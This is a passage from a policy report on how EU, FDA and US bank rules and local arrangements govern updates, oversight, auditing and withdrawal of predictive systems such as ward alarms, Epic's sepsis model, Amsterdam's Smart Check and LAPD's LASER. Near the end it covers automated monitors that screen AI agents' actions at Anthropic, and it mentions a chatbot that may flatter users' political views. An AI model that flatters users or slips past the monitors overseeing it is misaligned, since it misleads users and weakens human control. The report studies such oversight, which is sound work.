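The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date applies to a ward alarm that counts as a medical device, and until then existing device law governs changes to it.

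According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. A private hospital's alarm from 2027 could therefore stay outside the Act for years. Its provider might be reluctant to correct the prediction target if that would bring the alarm under the Act.

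The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the European Commission to develop guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. The Commission does not appear to have issued any by early December 2026. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. The guidelines it published in November 2026 concern transparency, as Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains.

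Technical standards offer little help so far. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. For now, providers will have to interpret the definition themselves. Even when guidelines appear, they will not bind the Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the Act is final.

### The FDA's change plan

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what a manufacturer should include in such a plan. The agency finalised the guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan is optional, and covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission to the FDA. It has three parts:

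- **Description of modifications:** each change the manufacturer intends to make, and how the changed device should perform.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the performance it must reach.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol reduces those risks.

The manufacturer can release a new version without another FDA review if the version matches the description and the manufacturer has followed the protocol and met its criteria. It still has to document the change in its quality records. If the version departs from the plan, the manufacturer has to work out whether the ordinary rules require a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one.

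The impact assessment should help show that the changed device will be as safe and effective as the unchanged version. For an alarm, this depends on the retraining effect. On the ward, replacing a score of 50% with one of 10% raised the rate of shock from 10% to 42%, so the new version was clearly less effective.

A poorly chosen test in the protocol could let through an update that should be blocked. Suppose the plan allows an update whenever the new version has a lower squared error than the old one. Whether the new version passes then depends on which patients the manufacturer uses for the test.

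| Test patients | Share in shock | Error of old version (50%) | Error of new version (10%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest patients, with the alarm in use | 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 | New version passes |
| Holdout set | 50% | 0.25 | 0.41 | New version fails |

If the manufacturer used only the latest patients' data, it would approve the harmful version and reject one that correctly predicted the baseline risk of 50%. It could make this mistake while following its plan exactly.

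A plan can account for the alarm's own effect if it specifies suitable data and outcomes. The description could provide for annual retraining on a holdout set. The protocol could require the developer to test the model on patients whose records were not used for training, then release it on randomly chosen wards with a limit on any rise in shock. The impact assessment could estimate the harm to patients who go without the score. The FDA's three parts can include all of this, but a reviewer has to know to ask for it.

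Liley and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2021 about an earlier FDA proposal to let developers update a model if they had a way to monitor its performance. They called the proposal "potentially seriously flawed" because of naive updating. Monitoring that only compares scores with outcomes can miss the bias. European regulators at the time treated an updated score as a new tool that needed its own evaluation. That was more costly, but an evaluation on a holdout set would have revealed the bias.

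The objection is weaker against the current guidance, because the FDA reviews methods and performance criteria before it authorises a plan. It can refuse a protocol that tests a model on outcomes the model has influenced. But if the reviewer overlooks that influence, one authorisation could allow a series of biased updates.

### Guidance for models in banks

American banking regulators leave more to the banks. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2). It replaces SR 11-7, from 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering.

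The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers complex statistical, economic and financial models, including machine-learning models, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. A machine-learning model that scores payments for fraud is therefore covered, while an AI agent that investigates the flagged payments is not. The agencies still expect a bank to decide, through its own risk management, what controls such an agent needs. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

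SR 26-2 recommends "effective challenge", in which objective experts critically examine a model throughout its life. They need enough knowledge to understand it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence in the bank to get it changed. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if the bank takes extra care, for example by limiting how it uses the model.

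Banks should also compare a model's outputs with real outcomes. If the difference repeatedly exceeds the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The passage on this comparison does not mention that the model may have changed the outcomes or prevented the bank from observing them. In the earlier fraud example, checking the payments the model allowed would reveal nothing about the 7,000 honest ones it would have blocked. The guidance also defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, so honest customers' blocked payments may get little attention unless they cost the bank money.

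The same principles apply to models from vendors, even if a vendor keeps its code, data or methods secret. The bank should still understand the model's design and performance, have someone validate it, and monitor its results.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking practices.

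### One proposal under all three sets of rules

Suppose a hospital wants its alarm to predict baseline risk, so it plans to hide the alarm's scores for a randomly chosen group of patients and then retrain the alarm on their records. Assume that an ethics committee has accepted this holdout set, and that the alarm is a high-risk system to which the EU rules already apply.

In the EU, the holdout set alone is probably not a substantial modification, since the model and its purpose stay the same. It might count as testing in real-world conditions, which Article 60 of the Act allows for high-risk systems with a plan, registration, official oversight and the participants' informed consent. But the article seems to be written for people on whom a provider tries out a system, and held-out patients go without it. If it did apply, the hospital would need patients' consent, so the held-out group would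 be made up of volunteers instead of being random.

Retraining for baseline risk is more likely to be a substantial modification, unless the provider planned for it in the initial assessment. The provider has to explain the new meaning of the scores in the instructions for staff, the hospital may have to move its thresholds, and the scores will no longer match observed outcomes. These changes affect the requirements on accuracy and on information for users, even if the purpose is still, as a provider could argue, to warn staff about shock. If the hospital makes the change itself, it will probably become the provider.

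If the provider had planned for ordinary annual retraining, it might be able to continue it without a new assessment. The rules would then make it easier to repeat the bias than to correct it. A provider of a new alarm can avoid this by including the holdout set and the definition of baseline risk in the initial assessment.

The FDA's system has a similar drawback. If the alarm's plan covers only retraining on recent records, it does not cover the new target. The manufacturer would probably need a new submission, because the change could significantly affect the alarm's safety. It could also use that submission to get a new plan authorised, so that later retraining on holdout sets would need no further review. Hiding some patients' scores does not alter the device, so the holdout set alone may not need a submission.

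SR 26-2 does not apply to hospitals, but a bank could similarly propose to release 5% of the payments its fraud model would block and retrain the model on the results. The guidance does not require the bank to get a supervisor's approval first. The main check would be the bank's own experts, who would have to decide whether the better data justified the extra fraud.

If the hospital voluntarily followed the bank guidance, a careless outcome check could undo the correction. The hospital's validators would see that the new model scores patients at 50% while only 10% go into shock. They might recalibrate the scores to 10%, which would be naive updating again. The guidance allows a better check, because it recommends comparing outputs with the "corresponding" outcomes in light of the model's objectives. For a model of baseline risk, those are the outcomes in the holdout set, where half the patients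 go into shock, so a score of 50% is correct.

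## Who has the right to change the system, and who has the means

A hospital can decide that its alarm should forecast baseline risk but have no way to make it do so. Deciding requires authority, the recognised right to choose a change, which may come from a law, a contract or a job description. Carrying out the decision requires access, the practical ability to make or inspect the change through the code, the model's weights, the data or the logs. A medical director may have authority but lack access, which may instead belong to an engineer at the alarm's supplier who has no authority to choose the change.

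Hospitals also differ in how much access they have to a model. One may be able to read the formula but not change it, while another may be able to change the alert threshold without having seen the formula.

### What the correction needs

Correcting an alarm for its own effect takes four things, which different parties often hold.

| What the correction needs | Who often holds it | What happens without it |
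|---|---|---|
| The model, with its code and training method | The provider | Nobody can refit it |
| Records of alerts, responses and outcomes | The hospital | A prevented shock looks the same as a false alarm |
| Control of the response | Ward managers | The alarm's effect can change after somebody has measured it |
| Permission to withhold or randomise scores | An ethics committee, regulator or legislature | Estimates of baseline risk rest on assumptions or old data |

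Control of the response is easy to overlook. In the earlier example where one nurse replaced the team, the score and the share of patients who go into shock both settled at 35.7%. Suppose nobody tells the supplier about the change, so it still believes that treatment lowers the risk of shock by 0.8 times the score. To recover baseline risk from ordinary records, it adds back the shocks it thinks treatment prevented:

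0.357 + 0.8 × 0.357 = 0.643

The supplier concluded that the baseline risk was 64%, when it was still 50%. The manager had the right to change the staffing, and the supplier's arithmetic was correct, but neither had the other's information.

### A vendor's model in a hospital's hands

Control of the Epic Sepsis Model is divided between its developer and the hospitals that use it. The model warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, built it, but each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, more than half of US hospitals use the model.

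The choice of threshold greatly affects how many alerts are false. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, reports Epic's own figures for two thresholds. At 40%, half of the flagged patients have sepsis, and at 4%, only 16% do. Staff who answer every alert would therefore see two patients for each real case at the higher threshold and about six at the lower one.

A June 2021 study of nearly 30,000 patients in University of Michigan hospitals criticised Epic's sepsis model. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold. Epic said a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one suits the doctors and nurses on the ward. Epic also told TechTarget that the model needs fine-tuning before use, and that hospital administrators can see its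 full formula and inputs.

By Epic's account, hospitals could inspect and configure the model. This would make a hospital responsible for a badly chosen threshold, which is fair only if it has people who can test one. The University of Michigan reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Changing the threshold affects how many patients the model flags but not how it ranks them, so a hospital where the ranking is poor needs a different model.

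Epic later changed this division of control. Hospitals now supply the training data, and Epic chooses what the model predicts. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents that recommend training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use. Epic also changed its definition of sepsis to an international consensus definition called Sepsis-3. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes a spokesperson who said that doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped choose it.

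Dutta, McMurry and Tasi evaluated a locally trained sepsis model and found that its accuracy and how much warning it gave varied considerably with the definition of sepsis. The model also produced many false positives, which they thought could limit its usefulness unless the hospital chose the threshold carefully.

Local training can also become naive updating when a hospital has used the old model for years, because the hospital's records already reflect that model's alerts. Epic cannot correct for this without knowing how staff responded to the alerts, and the hospital may not be able to correct for it without changing Epic's training method.

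Hospitals often have limited control over models they buy. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, write that hospitals have a right and a duty to monitor the models they use, but that a licence may forbid them to recalibrate or retrain one. They cite a case in which proprietary tools were deactivated because their performance had dropped. A hospital bound by such a licence can switch a model off but cannot repair it. A small hospital with few patients and no data scientists would need more than permission to retrain a model, so Davis and colleagues suggest exploring whether such hospitals could pool their data through existing health information networks.

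A hospital can greatly change how a model performs without changing the model. In February 2021, Vanderbilt University Medical Center began applying its suicide-risk model to a much broader group of patients. The number of patients staff had to screen to find one at risk rose from a monthly median of 19 to 136, but among the original group it was 22. Vanderbilt had built the model and knew what had changed. An outside supplier that saw only the overall figures might have concluded that the model was failing and refitted it.

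### A city that held both

Amsterdam's city government had authority over its welfare model, Smart Check, and full access to it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the model's history. City staff began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which benefit applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

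Smart Check used a type of model that lets people see how it arrives at a score. It considered 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 were sent for investigation, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and asked the city to run tests on the data.

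The first version of the model looked biased against foreigners, because it wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. It also looked biased against the Dutch, because 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged had done nothing that warranted investigation, compared with 33.3% of the others it flagged. City officials chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because they wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. This was a value judgement, and having the code did not make the officials better qualified to make it.

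To reduce the gap, the city reweighted its training records. Among applications worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the rest. In tests, the gap between these groups nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

These weights differ from those that correct selective labels. They rebalanced nationalities among the people whom caseworkers had investigated, but did not allow for how likely caseworkers had been to investigate each person. More than half of the training records carried the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. If the training records differed from live applications only in this proportion, the conversion would be

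live odds = training odds × 0.07/0.93

A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 in training but only 0.096 in live use, where the probability is about 9%. The true share of applications worth investigating may not be 7%, which is only the share caseworkers flagged. But the calculation suggests why a threshold of 0.56 might flag far too many people.

In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model increased the number of investigations instead of reducing it, and it was hardly better than the manual process at finding applications that deserved investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of its earlier bias. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess of investigations, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

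Accounts differ on how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the manual process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison with caseworkers relies on figures from before the pilot.

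The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Retraining it on the pilot's investigations would have meant using cases the model itself had selected. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, says staff could also refer applications the model had not flagged. Those cases would have helped a little, but staff would have chosen them on suspicion, so they could not replace a random sample.

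The people with the most at stake had asked the city to stop long before. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, first discussed the plan in autumn 2021. Its objections led the city to use fewer variables and drop age, and Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) calls its input valuable. But in March 2022 the council had asked the city to end the whole experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

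The Participation Council's request had no binding force, and the city went ahead with the pilot. Members of the elected city council learned of it only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to vote. In November 2023, 20 months after the Participation Council's request, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced that he had decided to stop the pilot.

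### Who should decide

A provider has a good claim to control the model itself. It has the code and the testing tools, and can correct a fault for every customer at once. Central control is also necessary for comparing hospitals by score. If each hospital recalibrated a readmission score to its own results, they would all look average. But a provider does not know what happens on each ward after an alert, and may gain more from a better accuracy figure than from better care.

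The hospital knows its patients, treats them and owes them a duty of care. Davis and colleagues point out that clinicians may notice a tool is failing before it shows up in any performance measure. These are strong reasons to let hospitals set thresholds and responses. But hospitals have limited data and expertise, and they also pay for the response. A hospital short of nurses has a reason to raise its threshold even if more patients then go into shock.

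Regulators are better placed to notice harm spread thinly across many hospitals or harm to people who have no contract with anyone. They can require providers to disclose information and can refuse to authorise a change. However, they learn about a system mainly from the documents and incident reports they receive, and they cannot decide each night how many nurses should answer an alarm.

An elected body has the best claim to decide whose interests count for more, for example when a city chooses whether to equalise needless investigations across nationalities or make a flag equally reliable for each. Voters can replace representatives who choose badly, but not a data scientist. However, a city council may lack the time and knowledge to examine a model, and a majority may care little about a small group that the system treats badly.

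The people being scored are harmed by the system's errors and know what an investigation is like. They can also ask questions that developers miss, as the Participation Council did when it asked whether Smart Check would benefit its members at all. But they usually lack access to the model and have no power over it. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in the design of such systems. A right to be involved need not include a veto, however, because some people would benefit from a detector that misses fraud.

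None of these claims justifies giving one party full control. For the ward alarm, it seems reasonable for the provider to refit the model, the hospital to set the threshold and the response, and an ethics committee to approve a holdout set. A change that affects more than one of these decisions would need agreement from each party responsible. If the provider switched the prediction target to baseline risk, for example, the hospital would have to review its threshold at the same time. For a welfare score, elected representatives should decide before development begins whether the city may use one and which errors matter most.

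### Stopping unauthorised changes

Dividing authority on paper does not prevent someone with access from acting alone. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is not a monitoring system, but its settings were open to the same kind of misuse. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports xAI's statement that an "unauthorized modification" took place early on 14 May 2025. Somebody had edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's question. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions.

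xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its system prompts, review changes more strictly and set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. It already had a review process, which the person responsible had got around, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had blamed an earlier incident in February on an unauthorised change too. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that the company did not explain how an unauthorised person could have such extensive access, or why the change went unnoticed at first. The claim that nobody had authorised the change also rests on xAI's word.

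Users noticed the problem with Grok within hours because the answers were so strange. A similar change to a ward alarm would be harder to spot. If someone raised the threshold from 20% to 25%, nurses would see fewer alerts and have little reason to question the change.

The usual safeguard is to separate duties, so that the person who proposes a change cannot approve it. The software should enforce this by blocking the release of a new version or threshold until a second person approves it. Amsterdam separated duties similarly for individual applications. One employee checked the model's flag, a second investigated, and a third from another department decided on the benefit.

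If a change could affect who gets treatment, the second person to approve it should also be someone who understands the response, such as a senior nurse. Another engineer can check whether a refitted model runs correctly, but might approve an update because it lowers the squared error on recent patients, a test that favoured the version that caused more shock on the ward.

A log should record each change, the reason for it, the old and new settings, and who approved it. The people making changes should not be able to edit the log. The log is also necessary for measuring the system's own effect. For example, a developer who doesn't know that the threshold changed in March will mix the different responses from before and after the change in one training set.

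Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, limits the damage from a bad change but does not remove its effects from the data. Suppose a faulty version runs on the ward for six weeks. Restoring the old one takes minutes, but the next retraining will still include six weeks of data from patients whose care the faulty version influenced. The developer can use the log to find those records and exclude them or analyse them separately. In an emergency, one person should be able to restore the last approved version without a second approval, but the same person should not be able to release a new one.

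AI agents make it harder to separate duties because they can write changes faster than people can review them. Anthropic's figures from September 2026 show how one company handles this in its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic says that Claude is not fully autonomous in any area it measured. About 30,000 agents work at once on the company's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in all. A second automated system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach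 a person. Software therefore clears almost every action, while people supervise the larger tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review of code had become the bottleneck. Anthropic's figures are self-reported and do not measure how many harmful changes get through. If a hospital's supplier used agents to refit an alarm, a named person should still approve each release, and no agent should be able to release a version without that approval.

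### Contracts and supplier upgrades

A hospital can use its contract to get some of the access it lacks. The contract could require the supplier to provide every score with the model version and threshold used, and either to let the hospital recalibrate the model or to recalibrate it on request. It could also give the hospital notice before an upgrade, a trial period in which both versions run on the same patients, and the right to keep the old version if the new one does worse. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small clinic probably cannot. Davis and colleagues therefore want national organisations and policymakers, as well as hospitals, to press for better documentation and fewer restrictions on local updates.

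Without these terms, a supplier can change a system even if its customer does nothing. In another variant of CERRE's hiring example, the vendor replaces the general-purpose AI model underlying its product with a newer one, which significantly changes the product's accuracy. Whether the retailer can refuse the upgrade depends on the contract.

The College of Policing's *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies* advises British police forces to watch for supplier upgrades that could affect an AI tool's performance or compliance, and to appoint a product manager to monitor the tool. Forces should also set limits in advance. If the tool breaches one, people should review, retest and retrain it and refer it back to the force's ethics committee. Chief constables remain accountable for the technology they buy and authorise.

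Limits set in advance are useful because the force can act on them without the supplier's agreement. Retraining is a riskier remedy, but the guidance also recommends it at regular intervals, even when the tool has not breached any limit. For a tool that directs patrols, each round of retraining could strengthen the feedback loop that Lum and Isaac simulated for Oakland, unless the force weights the findings or sends some patrols at random.

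### Authority to withdraw the system

During routine maintenance, the provider and the reviewer can take for granted that there will be a next version. The provider asks how to update the model and the reviewer asks whether the update is safe, but they might not have to ask whether the system should still be in use. Someone needs the authority to ask that question and act on the answer.

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan think many systems would fail such a test. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, they examine algorithms, such as pretrial risk scores, that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and base decisions on those predictions. They apply their objections to eight prominent cases. They object, for example, that an accurate prediction does not show which intervention would help, that developers often predict something easier to measure than what they care about, and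 that giving people a real chance to contest decisions undermines the promised efficiency. They argue that redesigning the systems does not easily fix these flaws, and that developers should therefore have to prove that a system is not harmful.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, made a similar argument against Smart Check. He said the city had used every tool of responsible AI on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". Smart Check may fall outside Wang and colleagues' definition, because it looked for errors in an existing application instead of predicting a future event, but the objections about measurement and contestability still apply.

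One reply is that someone must still make the decisions after a system is withdrawn. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

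This is a good reason to compare a system with whatever would replace it, but it does not justify Smart Check, which increased investigations without finding problems more reliably. There are also alternatives besides an algorithm or the old process. De Zwart suggested looking for people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money spent on the project could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a consultancy contract.

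Another reply is that some of the objections can be tested. If a randomised trial shows that fewer patients die on wards with an alarm, that version of the alarm has led to better decisions, whatever is true of prediction in general. Being able to contest a decision also matters less to a patient who gets an unnecessary visit from a nurse than to a claimant who has to disclose her bank records. The burden of proof should therefore be heaviest for systems that impose penalties or intrusive checks, and good trial results could be enough to justify a ward alarm.

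The people running a project are poorly placed to decide alone whether to stop it, because they have spent years on it and can usually think of one more improvement to try. It would be better if, before launch, a body outside the project set the conditions for stopping, such as a rise in needless investigations or a gap between groups above a stated size. If the pilot met one of those conditions, the project team would have to argue for continuing.

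Switching off a system also takes preparation. The College of Policing advises forces to work out in advance how switching off one AI tool would affect other systems. In CERRE's hospital example, the ward alarm takes its thresholds from the surgical risk score, so withdrawing the score would leave the alarm without one of its inputs. Staff may also have lost the habit of looking for signs that the alarm used to catch, so the rate of shock could rise above what it was before the alarm was introduced. A city can suspend a welfare score and return the applications to caseworkers the same afternoon, but a hospital that suspends an alarm needs extra nurses to check on patients from the moment it is switched off.

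## Checking a change and answering for it

Whoever decides whether to keep, change or withdraw a system needs to know what it has done so far. In a model audit, an auditor runs the model on a set of records and checks whether its scores are accurate and fair to different groups. A system that passes a model audit can still fail a deployment audit, in which the auditor works out what people's use of the system has caused.

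### One alarm in two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals buy the same alarm and set the same threshold. In each, the alarm flags 1,000 patients like those in the earlier example. Treatment lowers a flagged patient's risk of shock from 30% to 10%, and 220 of the 1,000 would go into shock without the alarm.

In one hospital the team treats 900 of the flagged patients, and 120 go into shock. In the other, false alerts about different patients take up so much time that the team reaches only 200, and 260 go into shock. The alarm has prevented 100 cases in the first hospital and added 40 in the second.

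A model audit would give both hospitals the same result, because the model returns the same score for the same readings. The hospitals differ in what staff did after the alert, which an auditor could not discover by testing the model, even on a million invented patients.

Even comparing scores with outcomes in live use can fail to show whether a model is still accurate. Davis and colleagues tracked a model of hospital readmissions that Vanderbilt uses to judge the quality of its care. In the last year of their data, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions may have begun to fall. They note that the hospital could have been preventing readmissions or the model could have been becoming miscalibrated. They may also have missed patients who were readmitted to a different hospital.

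For a deployment audit, the auditor needs:

- every version, threshold and prediction target the system has had, with the time of each change
- every score and alert, including alerts that staff saw and ignored
- what staff did, whether or not an alert prompted it
- what happened to each person, and whether anybody checked
- the same facts about a comparison group that the system did not touch

If each hospital stored only the alerts its team answered, the auditor would miss the harm in the example. The records would show a 10% rate of shock at both hospitals and omit the 800 patients whom one team never reached.

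Unlike the other records, the comparison group exists only if somebody arranged it beforehand. An auditor who arrives two years after launch may be able to recover deleted logs from a backup, but if nobody kept a comparison group, she has to estimate the effect with a weaker method, such as comparing patients on either side of the threshold.

### How much an auditor can see

Most of the debate about access concerns the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

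- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights, and lets her train it further to look for hidden abilities.
- Outside-the-box access covers the code, training data, documentation, internal test results and details of deployment.

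They argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every input, so the result depends on which questions the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the flaw. One of their examples is a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor limited to queries can only look for signs of flattery in the answers, while one with white-box access can check whether anything inside the model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If nothing does, that is much stronger evidence than the answers alone that the model treats both groups alike.

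On the ward where retraining cut the score from 50% to 10%, an auditor who could query both versions would notice the change. From the weights, she might work out which readings accounted for it. From the training data, she could learn that fewer recent patients had gone into shock and, if each record carried a version number, that the old alarm was running at the time. But she still couldn't tell how many patients the update had harmed. Casper and colleagues recognise that deployment details help an auditor judge a system's effects on society, but their definition of outside-the-box access does not list outcome records or a comparison group.

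*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries give concrete evidence about the actual system and work for any type of model. It also claims that the results are bound to match how the system would behave in practice. This is true of the system's scores but not of their consequences, as the case of the two hospitals shows.

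Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk with confidentiality agreements and on-site inspection, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. They also describe a scheme in which auditors write their tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. A hospital could protect patient records the same way. It would give the auditor invented records to develop her analysis on, run that analysis on the real records, and return only the totals.

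*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) later proposed that auditors of the most advanced developers look beyond the model to the whole company, including systems it uses only internally. Of its four levels of assurance, the lowest matches the best current practice, the next requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements, and the top two are not yet feasible. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators inside a company could in principle see internal uses and decisions that outside queries would not reveal. How much they learn will depend on the terms of the arrangement, and evidence of a chatbot's effects on its users would still have to come from those users' lives.

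Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind their conclusions, and a conclusion to lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops holding. This suits a system that is regularly retrained. For a ward alarm, the list should include the model version, the threshold and who answers an alert. If one nurse replaced the team answering alerts, a favourable deployment audit would lapse even though the supplier had changed nothing.

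### Los Angeles and the missing dates

In August 2018 the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the city's police, asked its inspector general to review the department's data-driven programmes. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes the department as helpful but its records as too poor to answer the main questions.

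One programme, Operation LASER, gave people points for gang membership, parole or probation, and arrests involving violence or guns. Each police area was supposed to keep a list of its 12 highest scorers, called chronic offenders, for officers to seek out. LASER also marked zones with a lot of gun crime for extra patrols. PredPol, the forecasting software, marked small areas where it predicted vehicle crime.

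The points created a feedback loop, because officers could raise a listed man's score by seeking him out and questioning him. A person gained one point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years, which the department explained as a recorded interview linked to an incident with a gun. The database showed 20 to 45 contacts for several people. But it marked people as active or inactive with a checkbox and stored no dates, so nobody could use it to compare a man's contacts before and after he was listed. The inspectors could not work out how many people had been on the list at any given time, or for how long.

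The inspectors also could not reconstruct why people were in the database. Of the 637 people in it, 112 had no points at all, and two of the eight areas the inspectors visited did not use the point system. Each person was supposed to be described to officers in a notice called a bulletin. The inspectors chose 101 active cases for a closer look and received no bulletin for 42 of them. The department had no policy on how long to keep bulletins.

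The database contained 2,250 updates about listed people, and about a third described arrests. For around half of all the updates, the inspectors could not tell whether the programme had prompted the activity or an analyst had noted something that would have happened anyway. This is the information a deployment audit most needs, and without it the inspectors could not say how many arrests the list had caused.

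Records of patrols had different faults. Officers' cars logged 138,498 hours in LASER zones in 2018, but 51% of those hours came from cars that were not in service. Three zones included police premises, and cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of the total. For PredPol, the department's two tracking systems gave such different figures that the inspectors gave up their analysis by area. One system showed 3,877 hours of patrols in the Devonshire area and 9 in the Harbor area, while the other showed 901 and 373.

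The available figures were mostly inconclusive. Violent crime fell by 5% inside LASER zones between 2017 and 2018, and by 4% outside them in the same areas. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven areas and the same or worse in six. Analysts had chosen the zones because crime there was high, and unusually high figures tend to fall on their own. About 74% of visits to PredPol locations in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, so many officers were probably driving past. If those records are right, the software's own effect may have been small.

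In the department's randomised trial of 2011 to 2013, patrols to places the algorithm chose cut expected crime by 7.4%, twice the reduction from patrols to places analysts chose, according to a study the inspectors cite. By 2019 PredPol was available in every area, but the department had no such comparison for its current use.

The inspectors recommended that the department record when and why it added each person, when the person became active or inactive, and the purpose and result of every activity. They also asked for a retention policy, regular public reports and independent evaluations. MuckRock covered the missing evidence in *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit* reports that the police chief, Michel Moore, planned to end the programme that listed people. Courthouse News' *LAPD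 Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* adds that the department would rework its methods for concentrating officers in high-crime areas.

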